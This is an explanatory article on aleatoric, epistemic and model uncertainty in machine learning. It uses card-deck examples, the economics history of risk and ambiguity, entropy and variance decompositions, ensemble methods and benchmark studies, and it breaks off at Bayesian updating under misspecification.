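# Epistemic, aleatoric and model uncertainty in AI decision-making

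## What are the three kinds of uncertainty?

An agent, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, faces uncertainty when it has to act without knowing what will follow. The uncertainty is called aleatoric when the outcome depends on chance, epistemic when the agent lacks knowledge that it could obtain, and model uncertainty when the models it reasons with may all be wrong. The distinction matters for AI because a learning system often reports a single figure, such as a 50% probability, which looks the same whatever the cause, even though the sensible response differs. Sometimes the agent should accept the odds, sometimes it should collect data, and sometimes its user should stop trusting the model.

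### Three decks of cards

A dealer holds a deck of black and red cards. A player names a colour, the dealer draws one card at random, and the player wins €20 if the colour matches and nothing if it does not. The dealer then returns the card and shuffles, so the make-up of the deck stays the same from draw to draw. The deck on the table is one of these:

- Deck A: half of the cards are black, and the player knows this.
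- Deck B: either 25% or 75% of the cards are black, and nobody says which.
- Deck C: the deck probably has one of the two compositions that B might have, but it may hold some other share of black cards.

The decks and the prize come from an experiment in *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023), which found that people will pay to avoid each added layer of uncertainty. In the experiment's version of deck C, "probably" meant a chance of at least 50%.

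The best forecast for deck A is a 50% chance of black. For deck B it is also 50% if the player gives the two compositions equal weight (half of 25% plus half of 75%). The dealer has not said which composition is likelier, so equal weighting is an assumption, but it is a natural one, and Aydogan and colleagues confirmed in a separate test that people weigh the two evenly. For deck C, the player can reach 50% only by assuming something about compositions that nobody has described.

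So a single bet on A or B wins €10 on average, whichever colour the player names. The reasons for doubt differ, as the player would find by watching a hundred draws from each deck before betting. After the draws from deck A, the next card is as uncertain as the first was. The draws from deck B almost settle its composition, because a deck that is 75% black will show about 75 black cards and the other about 25. The draws from deck C might include 50 black cards, which neither of the named compositions would plausibly produce, so the player would have to conclude that the list of possibilities was wrong.

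*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about an outcome that remains when the agent knows the correct probabilities given the available information. Deck A involves only this kind of uncertainty. Deck B also involves it, because a player who learned that the deck was 75% black would still lose a quarter of all bets on black.

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which of the models or parameter values under consideration is correct. Deck B has it because the player cannot yet tell which of two candidates is correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast it with aleatoric uncertainty using a coin flip and a Swahili word. A person guessing how a coin will land gives heads a 50% chance. A person who knows no Swahili, guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail, may also say 50%, but could settle the question with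 a dictionary, while no similar source could tell them how the coin will land.

*Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether any model under consideration is adequate. Of the three decks, only C involves it. *Misspecification* means that the true process lies outside the set of models the agent considers. Either can occur without the other. If deck C turns out to be 75% black, the player had good reason to doubt the models, but there was no misspecification. A player who confidently mistakes a deck that is 40% black for deck B has a misspecified set of models but no model uncertainty.

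A hospital may use an AI system to predict each patient's risk. As *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) points out, two patients who match on every input of the best possible model may still have different outcomes, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The hospital could also retrain the system on another sample of the same size from the same population and get different estimates. The spread between such estimates reflects epistemic uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for particle physicists by Duarte, Seljak and Terao, gives a good example of model uncertainty, although it does not call it that. A classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs in well-lit studio photographs, then used on pictures taken indoors, in poor light, through a scratched lens. Its training compared many ways of sorting studio pictures, and perhaps none of them suits the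 new ones.

### Probability in plain terms

For the decks, a *model* is a rule that gives a probability to every outcome, such as "75% black". The *model class*, which machine-learning papers often call the "hypothesis space", is the set of models that the agent considers possible, here 25% black and 75% black. Statisticians call a setting M-closed when the true process belongs to this set and M-open when it does not. Duarte and colleagues apply these labels to machine learning.

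The agent's probabilities over its models are called its *prior* before it sees the data and its *posterior* afterwards. Suppose the agent gives each possible composition of deck B a prior of 50%, and the first card is black. A mostly black deck yields a black card three times as often as a mostly red one, so the odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, and the posterior is 75% for mostly black and 25% for mostly red. This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's prior by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

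The *predictive distribution* is the agent's probabilities for the next outcome, averaged over its models:

P(black) = Σ P(model) × P(black | model)

Before the first draw from deck B, this average is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, and after one black card it is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625. A neural network has a vast number of adjustable parameters instead of one unknown proportion, so the average covers all their possible settings. Duarte and colleagues argue that we have little insight into what a deep network's parameters mean, so a prior over them is "hardly well-justified", even if the resulting forecasts turn out to be good.

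These terms fit Deck C poorly. A prior of 50% on a model ordinarily means a 50% belief that the model is correct, which assumes that one of the listed models is correct. Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, suggest that the agent could instead read its prior as a belief about which model best approximates the truth. The arithmetic then still makes sense, but the average doesn't account for compositions that aren't on the list.

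*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. An even chance of black or red has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way outcome; a 75% chance of one colour has about 0.81 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The forecast for the first card has an entropy of 1 bit for both decks, so entropy alone is not enough to distinguish pure chance from ignorance that a few draws would remove.

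*Expected utility* is the average of the values that an agent puts on the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A player who values winning at 1 and losing at 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 on the first card from either deck A or deck B. An agent that maximises expected utility and must bet at once therefore has no reason to care which deck it faces. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue this way that the distinction is unnecessary. The two researchers grant that the argument has force when a choice is unavoidable, but reply that many agents can refuse to answer, wait, or find out more.

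### Knight, Ellsberg and the engineers

In a 1921 book, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for uncertainty that numerical probabilities can represent, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. According to *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), Knight meant by "uncertainty" cases in which the decision-maker does not know the relevant frequencies, cannot calculate the odds from first principles, or faces an event that is in some sense unique.

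Many economists doubted that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty made any difference to behaviour. Arrow (1951), in *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations*, wrote that Knight's uncertainties had surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities. Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage raised a deeper objection. If a person will bet on an event at some odds and not at others, an observer can infer a probability from the bets, whether or not any frequencies exist. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms of consistency acts as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. On this view, nearly all the uncertainty that Knight called unmeasurable can be measured.

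Ellsberg answered with two urns. Urn I contains 100 balls, red and black, in a ratio that the player does not know. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A bet pays $100 for the right colour. Most people, he reported, do not mind which colour they back within an urn, but they prefer to bet on Urn II whether the colour is red or black. No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. If the player prefers Urn II for red, the probability of red from Urn I must be below one half. If the player also prefers Urn II for black, the same must be true of black from Urn I, but the two probabilities have to add up to one. Ellsberg gathered his evidence under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he cited an almost identical experiment by J. S. Chipman that supported him.

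Another of Ellsberg's examples produces the conflict with a single urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) describes, a cautious player may prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets only adds a prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair, yet the preference reverses. That violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an event that pays the same in two bets should not affect the choice between them. People still disagree about whether this is an error. According to Ellsberg, Howard Raiffa thought people needed more practice in following the axioms, while Formenti considers the preference defensible, at least when the stakes are high.

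Economists now use the term *ambiguity* for situations in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. Ellsberg's two-colour urn is a larger version of deck B. An urn of 100 balls has 101 possible compositions and deck B has only two, but the player can still list them all and be certain that the list includes the right one. Aydogan and colleagues observe that such an urn rules out misspecification. Researchers had therefore learned very little about deck C from sixty years of Ellsberg-style experiments.

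*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the history of the words "aleatory" and "epistemic". "Aleatory" comes from the Latin for dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge. In 1975 the philosopher Ian Hacking used "aleatory" for probability as the stable frequency of an event and "epistemic" for probability as a degree of belief, two notions that were both in use between Pascal and Laplace. Writers on risk and engineering, including Stephen Hora in 1996 and Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen in 2009, then applied the terms to uncertainty in modelling, and machine-learning researchers adopted them from these writers in the 2010s.

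In economics, Lars Peter Hansen set out a three-layer scheme of uncertainty in 2014 and developed it in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016). *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2017), a later set of slides, briefly defines the three layers. Risk is uncertainty within a model, where the probabilities are known but the outcome is not. Ambiguity is uncertainty across models, where the weight each model deserves is unknown. Misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves, which are approximations with unknown flaws. A minister who consults several experts faces all three, because each expert gives a probability, the experts disagree, and all of them may be wrong.

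Arrow's name often appears beside this scheme, but he seems to have contributed little to it. Aydogan and colleagues credit him only with "early insights", while Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, attribute the three-way division to Hansen's work, both alone and with Marinacci. Arrow's article surveyed how economists, philosophers and statisticians had described uncertainty. The last layer is newer. Decision theorists since Abraham Wald in 1950 had commonly assumed that the correct model was somewhere in the set, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that formal theory had largely neglected the possibility that it was not, although practising statisticians had worried about this for decades.

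### One name, several meanings

The engineers' division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has no separate category for the doubt that deck C adds, which is whether the class of model is right. This mattered little for Hora, who counted not knowing the right class of model as epistemic uncertainty. But according to Gruber and colleagues, deep neural networks are so flexible that researchers began to assume, mostly without saying so, that the class must contain the true model. On that assumption, only the correct parameter values are unknown, and more training data will reveal them. Gruber and colleagues reject the assumption because it holds only if the network receives every relevant input without measurement error, and in many applications it does not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) also objects to limiting epistemic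 uncertainty to parameter values.

Many writers still distinguish only two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty "concerns the model itself" and shrinks as data accumulate. Much machine-learning writing goes further and calls doubt about parameters "model uncertainty". Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn against this in a footnote. They use "model uncertainty" for doubt about the choice of hypothesis space, and they trace the confusion to the word "model", which may mean a whole family of functions or one member of it. According to Duarte and colleagues, physicists usually use "the model" to mean the theory and the simulated detector, while in machine learning it means the trained function.

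Other labels also have conflicting meanings. Machine-learning authors describe aleatoric uncertainty as "statistical" and irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty as "systematic" and reducible. But when a particle physicist runs the same experiment for longer, the statistical error shrinks and the systematic error stays. In economics, "Knightian uncertainty" often means ambiguity, but Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, lists it with "deep" and "ontological" uncertainty as a name for doubt about the whole frame of analysis. Fauriat says a language model generated the essay's prose. Ghirri and colleagues use "model uncertainty" to cover all three of Hansen and Marinacci's layers.

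Some of this is a matter of taste, but combining epistemic and model uncertainty causes real problems. *Opportunities for Hybrid Modeling Approaches in Energy Systems optimization* (2025) equates epistemic uncertainty with "model-form uncertainty", the systematic gap between a model and the world, and claims that enough data can remove it. That is true for deck B, but generally false when the gap comes from a wrong set of models. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that such an error remains even with infinite data and perfectly stable training, and that only correcting the assumptions removes it. An engineer who doesn't distinguish the two may collect more data when the problem requires a different model.

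The table sets the main vocabularies side by side.

| | Chance (deck A) | Which model? (added by deck B) | Is any model adequate? (added by deck C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Marinacci | risk | ambiguity | misspecification |
| Hüllermeier and Waegeman | aleatoric | approximation uncertainty, a part of epistemic | model uncertainty, a part of epistemic |
| Gruber and colleagues | aleatoric | estimation uncertainty, a part of epistemic | model uncertainty, a part of epistemic |
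| *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* | aleatoric | estimation uncertainty, a part of epistemic | model and applicability uncertainty, parts of epistemic |
| Usage adopted here | aleatoric | epistemic | model uncertainty |

From here on, "epistemic uncertainty" means only doubt about which model or parameter value on the agent's list is right, and "model uncertainty" means only doubt about the list itself. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021), a mathematical finance paper, also uses "model uncertainty" to mean misspecification. Neither definition depends on whether the agent can reduce its uncertainty. Most textbooks apply that test, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes it.

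## How can a learning system separate noise from missing knowledge?

The forecast for the first card is 50% for both decks A and B, so its entropy is also the same. For deck A the forecast comes from a single model, while for deck B it is the average of two models that disagree. A learning system can therefore tell noise from missing knowledge by keeping several models and comparing their forecasts before averaging them.

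### Splitting the entropy

The standard method rests on an identity from information theory, in which E stands for an average over the models:

H(outcome) = E[H(outcome | model)] + I(outcome; model)

The left side is the entropy of the predictive distribution, which measures total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the models' individual forecasts, weighted by each model's posterior probability. As *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, fixing on one model removes the uncertainty between models, so the entropy that remains in that model's forecast is a natural measure of chance. The last term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the outcome and the model. It measures how much the entropy of the outcome is expected to fall when the agent learns which model is correct.

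*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* credits the approach to Depeweg and colleagues, whose 2018 paper on Bayesian deep learning is one of the two origins of current practice. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that Houlsby and colleagues had already proposed the formula in 2011 for active learning, in which a system chooses the examples it learns from.

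Deck A has only one model, with an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Each possible composition of deck B has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the average is also 0.811 bits. That part is aleatoric, and the remaining 0.189 bits of the 1-bit total are epistemic. Each black card drawn from deck B triples the odds that the deck is mostly black, so three in a row raise them from 1:1 to 27:1.

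| Cards seen | Weight on "75% black" | Forecast for black | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deck A, any | – | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deck B, none | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Deck B, one black | 75% | 62.5% | 0.954 | 0.811 | 0.143 |
| Deck B, two black | 90% | 70% | 0.881 | 0.811 | 0.070 |
| Deck B, three black | 96.4% | 73.2% | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.027 |

The epistemic part falls on average as cards are drawn, but a single card can raise it. If a red card follows the first black one, the odds return to 1:1 and the epistemic part goes back up to 0.189.

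Mutual information is symmetric, so 0.189 bits is also the amount that the first card should reveal about the deck. Before the draw, the player's uncertainty about the deck's composition is 1 bit. After one card of either colour, the weights are 75% and 25%, which have an entropy of 0.811 bits. Houlsby and colleagues used mutual information this way, to find the observation that would teach a system most about its models. The epistemic part is smaller than the player's uncertainty about the deck, because only 0.189 bits of that uncertainty bear on the next card.

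### Splitting the variance

When the outcome is a number, researchers usually replace entropy with variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It splits in the same way:

Var(outcome) = E[Var(outcome | model)] + Var(E[outcome | model])

The first term is the average noise within each model, and the second is the spread between the models' mean predictions. A €20 bet on black from deck A pays €20 or nothing, with a variance of 100 (in squared euros), all of it aleatoric. The same bet on deck B also has a total variance of 100, but only 75 of that is aleatoric, the variance within either composition. The other 25 is epistemic, because the expected payout is €5 if the deck is mostly red and €15 if it is mostly black, each €5 away from the overall mean of €10. After three black cards, the epistemic variance falls to about 3.4.

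By this measure, a quarter of the uncertainty about the first card from deck B is epistemic, compared with 19% by entropy. The percentage of a system's uncertainty that is epistemic therefore means little unless the measure is given. The two measures usually rise and fall together, though. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), Smith and Gal showed in 2018 that the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information is proportional to the variance of the models' probabilities. For deck B, this term is 0.18 bits, close to the exact value of 0.189.

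### Getting the parts out of a neural network

A neural network that judges distances in a photograph normally returns one number per pixel. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, the other origin of current practice, gave the network a second output, the variance σ² of the noise at that pixel. Training then minimises the average of

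½ (y − ŷ)² / σ² + ½ log σ²

where y is the true distance and ŷ the predicted one. A large error costs less where the network has predicted a lot of noise, but the second term puts a price on every increase in σ². For any given squared error, the sum is lowest when σ² equals that error. Over many examples the network therefore learns the typical squared error for each sort of input, and nobody has to supply labels for the noise. A featureless wall should get a high figure, and a richly textured scene with strong perspective lines a low one.

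One network has one set of parameters, so this output does not capture epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set with a posterior over all possible settings. Nobody can calculate that posterior exactly for a large network, because the rescaling step in Bayes' rule would require a sum over every setting. Kendall and Gal approximated it with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and the Monte Carlo version goes on doing so when the network makes predictions. Repeated runs on one image then use different versions of the network and give different answers. If each of many runs returns its own ŷ and σ², the total variance is roughly

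(mean of ŷ² − square of mean ŷ) + mean of σ²

The part in brackets is the spread between the runs, which is epistemic, and the rest is aleatoric. This split gave 25 and 75 for the bet on deck B.

For classification, Kendall and Gal had the network predict a noise level for each input and add random noise of that size to the scores that it later converts into probabilities. A common alternative is to leave the scores unchanged, treat the probabilities from each run as one model's forecast, and apply the entropy split. Kendall and Gal argued that aleatoric uncertainty matters most with very large datasets, because the data remove most of the epistemic uncertainty. They added that a system with only a noise term cannot recognise inputs unlike any in its training data.

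Ensembles are simpler. An engineer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. The entropy of that average is the total uncertainty, the average of the networks' separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. If half the networks answer 25% and the other half 75%, the epistemic part is 0.189 bits, the same as for deck B. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of uncertainty to a patient seeing several doctors. Aleatoric uncertainty is like every doctor saying the case is too unclear to diagnose, and epistemic uncertainty is like the doctors giving confident diagnoses that contradict each other. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared ensembles to dropout and two related methods, and found that ensembles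 separated the two kinds best.

Training an ensemble takes a lot of computation, so it seldom has more than five to ten members. Wimmer and colleagues point out that such a small sample will miss the less probable models, which distorts the estimate of epistemic uncertainty most. The networks may also agree because they share a mistake, and none of these figures includes an error common to every model. The amount of disagreement depends on engineering choices too, and Heiss and colleagues list the learning rate, the batch size and whether each network trains on all the data or a random resample. Engineers generally make these choices for other reasons, so nothing ensures that the networks disagree by the right amount.

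Joint Uncertainty Calibration (JUCAL) corrects the uncertainty estimates of an ensemble of networks after training. The usual correction, temperature scaling, applies one constant to the averaged forecast, which makes it more or less confident overall. JUCAL uses two constants. The first sharpens or softens each network's forecast, and the second moves the networks' scores away from their mean or closer to it. JUCAL tries many pairs and keeps the one that gives the highest probability to the correct answers on data held back from training.

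In the ensemble split between 25% and 75%, using the second constant to double the spread of the scores turns odds of 3:1 into 9:1, so the networks' forecasts become 10% and 90%. The averaged forecast is still 50%, but the aleatoric part falls from 0.811 to 0.469 bits and the epistemic part rises from 0.189 to 0.531. Held-out data can test only the averaged forecast, so they determine the division between the two parts indirectly, through other inputs where the constants do change that forecast.

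Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of language models fine-tuned to classify text, each with between 17 million and 770 million parameters. It cut the standard penalty for poor probabilities by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most of the twelve datasets, five models with JUCAL also beat fifty models with temperature scaling. These gains in forecasting hold whether or not the two parts of the uncertainty are correctly labelled epistemic and aleatoric, though Heiss and colleagues call the paper preliminary.

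### Do the estimates come apart in tests?

A player can open deck B and count the cards, but nobody can check a photograph that way. To test how well a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, a researcher therefore needs a stand-in for the true amount of each. Much of the disagreement about whether the methods work comes from the choice of stand-in.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran the first large comparison, testing nineteen methods on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of forecasts that the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods on ImageNet, and was at least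 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. An image with a high aleatoric figure nearly always had a high epistemic figure too, so the epistemic figure added little information.

Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and the networks have had less training on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this correlation at 0.45 at most, well below what they had found. That upper limit is open to question, though, because they calculated it using epistemic estimates from another decomposition formula, which had shown the same high correlations.

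Mucsányi and colleagues then compared the methods with outside evidence. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used disagreement among people who had labelled the same image, measured as the entropy of the labels. Almost every method's scores had a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with this disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they mixed ordinary images with artificially corrupted ones and checked whether the corrupted images received higher scores. The weakest method ranked a corrupted image above an ordinary one 67.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from typical training images in the network's internal representation. Its designers' procedure trains it on the same sort of corruption, which gave it an unfair advantage that vanished when the researchers made the corruption stronger. But its scores were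 unrelated to human disagreement and had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary network. The researchers concluded that a separate tool for each kind of uncertainty was more promising than one formula.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, a paper that they revised in 2026, object to the use of correlation as evidence of failure. If the two kinds of uncertainty really do occur together in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be correlated. Nor is it enough to check that each estimate rises with its own kind of uncertainty, because a gauge of total uncertainty would pass both checks without separating anything. They propose changing one kind at a time and watching both estimates. To change epistemic uncertainty, they trained the same networks on anything from 1% to 100% of the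 data. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels. In each case one estimate should move and the other should stay still.

None of the methods fully separated noise from missing knowledge. The researchers tried four ways of approximating a Bayesian network on two image datasets, a wine dataset and a dataset of brain signals. The entropy split came closer than the split based on Kendall and Gal's noisy scores in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of approximation and dataset. With the entropy split, each estimate generally responded to its own kind of uncertainty, but the aleatoric estimate also tended to rise as the training set grew, when it should have stayed the same.

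A larger run on ImageNet gave a more encouraging result for the epistemic estimate. In an ensemble that de Jong and colleagues trained from scratch, this estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the loss of accuracy from smaller training sets, and almost none (0.015) with the loss from shuffled labels. The aleatoric estimate tracked label noise almost perfectly, but it tracked the size of the training set nearly as closely (0.95). So in this ensemble, the epistemic estimate roughly measured missing knowledge, while the aleatoric estimate responded to both noise and missing knowledge. The test compares averages over whole datasets, as the researchers acknowledge, so a good result does not guarantee that the split is right for a particular image.

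They also found that when they fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network, instead of training each from scratch, the copies hardly disagreed and the two estimates were almost completely mixed up. Mucsányi and colleagues had worked with pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain part of their result. This mixing is also a practical problem, because fine-tuning a pretrained network is a common way to build a new system.

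Heiss and colleagues nevertheless report results closer to the textbook pattern in fine-tuned language models. They compared ensembles trained on the full data with ensembles trained on a tenth of it. With the full data, the epistemic estimate was substantially lower on all six tasks for ensembles of fifty, and on five of six for ensembles of five. The aleatoric estimate did not fall consistently. One possible reason for the difference is that their ensembles drew on several distinct families of language model, whereas de Jong and colleagues used copies of a single network. However, the comparison is only half of a full test, because the researchers varied the size of the training set as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty but did not vary the noise to check whether the epistemic estimate would stay the same.

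Another approach estimates each kind of uncertainty from its own source from the start. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, a text classifier that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then derives its classification from them. The paper gives the example "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A classifier's prediction might be uncertain here because its training data contained few hedges like "I suppose", or because the writer was ambivalent. CREDENCE has five small predictors for each concept. The range of their predictions forms an interval of probabilities (a "credal" prediction), and the variance of those predictions is the epistemic score. A separate output, trained on disagreement between human annotators,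 gives the aleatoric score.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the classifier's mistakes as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and annotator disagreement as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. On restaurant reviews, a small version of CREDENCE had a correlation of 0.25 between its epistemic score and mistakes, and 0.74 between its aleatoric score and disagreement. The correlations for an ordinary ensemble were 0.20 and 0.35. CREDENCE's lead on disagreement is less impressive than it looks, because it had learned to predict annotator disagreement. On a dataset of emotions in text, its correlation with disagreement was only 0.18. Mistakes are also a poor proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because chance alone causes some of them. They argue that the two scores cannot end up measuring the same thing because they come from different parameters, but separate parts of a network can still learn to respond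 to the same features of a text.

The lowest correlation comes from software that follows people through video. In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of uncertainty from a network's internal representation, without an ensemble. Over 21,324 detections, the correlation between the two scores was 0.048. But the epistemic score is a weighted mix of three signs that an image is unfamiliar, and the researchers chose the weights partly to reduce its correlation with the aleatoric score. On one video sequence, the aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.48 with detection error, which is how badly the software's box around a person fitted the true one. Detection error is an imperfect check on aleatoric uncertainty because unfamiliar images also cause it, just as noise also causes mistakes in a text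 classifier. The researchers judged the epistemic score by whether it rose when images came from a different source but were no worse in quality. By switching to a larger network mainly when the epistemic score was high, the system saved about 60% of the computation with little loss of accuracy.

The aleatoric score in this system is a Mahalanobis distance. Mucsányi and colleagues found that a closely related measure was the best one for epistemic uncertainty and was unrelated to aleatoric uncertainty. They count corrupted images as unfamiliar, whereas Kumar and colleagues count blur and sensor noise as loss of information. A very blurred photograph may contain too little detail for anyone to identify the object and also be unlike anything in the training data. Until researchers agree on how to classify such cases, a method's good score on one test is weak evidence of how it would do on another.

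### Are entropy and mutual information the right measures?

Some of the difficulty comes from the formula itself, so better networks would not remove it. With two possible outcomes, total uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit, and the aleatoric and epistemic parts must add up to that total. If every model gives each outcome a 50% probability, the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part must be zero. De Jong and colleagues describe this as a major limitation and attribute the point to Wimmer and colleagues, who object to all three quantities in the formula.

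Wimmer and colleagues first criticise total entropy, which depends only on the averaged forecast. One player might consider every share of black cards from 0% to 100% equally likely, while another knows that the cards are all the same colour but not which. Both give a drawn card a 50% chance of being black, so both have a total entropy of 1 bit, although the second player knows far more about the deck. The epistemic part is only 0.28 bits for the first player and 1 bit for the second. Wimmer and colleagues think this is the wrong way round, because the first player seems to know nothing and a proper measure of epistemic uncertainty should, in their view, be highest for complete ignorance.

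Whether this counts against the measure depends on whether it is meant to capture ignorance of the deck or of the next card. The second player knows more about the deck, but learning its composition would tell that player the colour of the next card for certain. The first player would usually still be quite uncertain after learning the composition. Mutual information measures how much the agent would learn about the outcome, and on that reading both figures are correct. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that one could regard the uncertainty about the outcome as equal in the two cases. An agent betting on the next card can use the measure as it stands, but judging how well the agent understands the deck requires a different one.

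The objection to the aleatoric part is harder to answer. Averaging the models' entropies gives only the agent's best guess at the true amount of chance, and that guess may be too high or too low. This error doesn't appear with Deck B because its two possible compositions have the same entropy. But if a deck is equally likely to be 50% or 100% black, the true aleatoric uncertainty is either 1 bit or zero, while the formula gives 0.5 bits. If the first card is red, the player learns that the deck is the 50% one. The estimate of the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part then doubles to 1 bit, and the total rises from 0.81 to 1 bit.

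That alone does not explain why the aleatoric estimates in de Jong and colleagues' experiments tended to rise with more data. A red card raises the player's estimate to 1 bit but has only a 25% chance of appearing. A black card lowers the estimate to a third of a bit, so the probability-weighted average is still 0.5 bits. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can never expect its aleatoric estimate to rise or fall on average, because it would already have adjusted the estimate. A steady rise across many datasets therefore suggests that the networks approximate a Bayesian agent poorly, and that each is too confident when it has seen little data.

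Wimmer and colleagues want the epistemic part to stay the same if the models' forecasts all shift by the same amount. But for the same deck, it is 0.31 bits when the forecasts are 50% and 100%, and 0.19 bits when they are 25% and 75%, even though both pairs are equally far apart. Variance meets the requirement, giving 25 for the €20 bet in both cases.

Wimmer and colleagues conclude that it may not make sense to add aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into a total. Later work has not produced a clearly better formula. On ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues found that the entropy split had a much lower error (0.25) than two alternatives (0.41 and 0.42), where zero is perfect separation. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) and related work use a broader family of measures, based on scores that a forecaster can optimise only by giving honest probabilities.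 Entropy and variance both belong to that family, so the choice between them can depend on which errors matter most to the user.

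## What happens when none of an agent's models is right?

Suppose deck C is half black, but an agent treats it as deck B and considers only two possibilities, 25% black or 75% black. As the agent sees more cards, it will usually become more confident in one of these wrong answers, and its measured epistemic uncertainty will fall as it would if it were learning the truth.

### A hundred cards from deck C

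As with deck B, each black card triples the odds that the deck is 75% black and each red card divides them by three, so only the surplus of one colour over the other matters. If 100 draws give 54 black cards and 46 red, the surplus is eight and the odds that the deck is 75% black are 3⁸, or 6,561, to 1. A half-black deck gives a surplus of at least eight, in one colour or the other, in 48% of 100-draw runs, and chance determines which of the two false compositions the agent ends up believing.

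| After 54 black and 46 red | Agent's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next card is black | 75% | 50% |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.0001 bits | no model on the list is right |
| Average payout of a €20 bet on black | €15 | €10 |

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only compares the models on the list with each other. The 75% model fits these draws far better than the 25% model. Both fit badly, which the odds do not show. A deck that is 75% black should give about 75 black cards in 100 draws, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 4.3. The 54 observed is almost five standard deviations below that, and such a deck would give 54 or fewer about four times in a million. A 50% model, which was not on the list, fits the draws about 22,000 times better than the 75% model.

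In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, when the true process is not among the models, the posterior gathers on the model or models closest to the truth. Distance from the truth is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much higher a model's average loss is than that of the true probabilities. The loss on each card is −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the colour that came up. The model that gives black a 75% chance has a loss of 0.42 bits on a black card and 2 bits on a red one, which averages 1.21 bits on a half-black deck. The true probabilities have an average loss of 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.21 bits.

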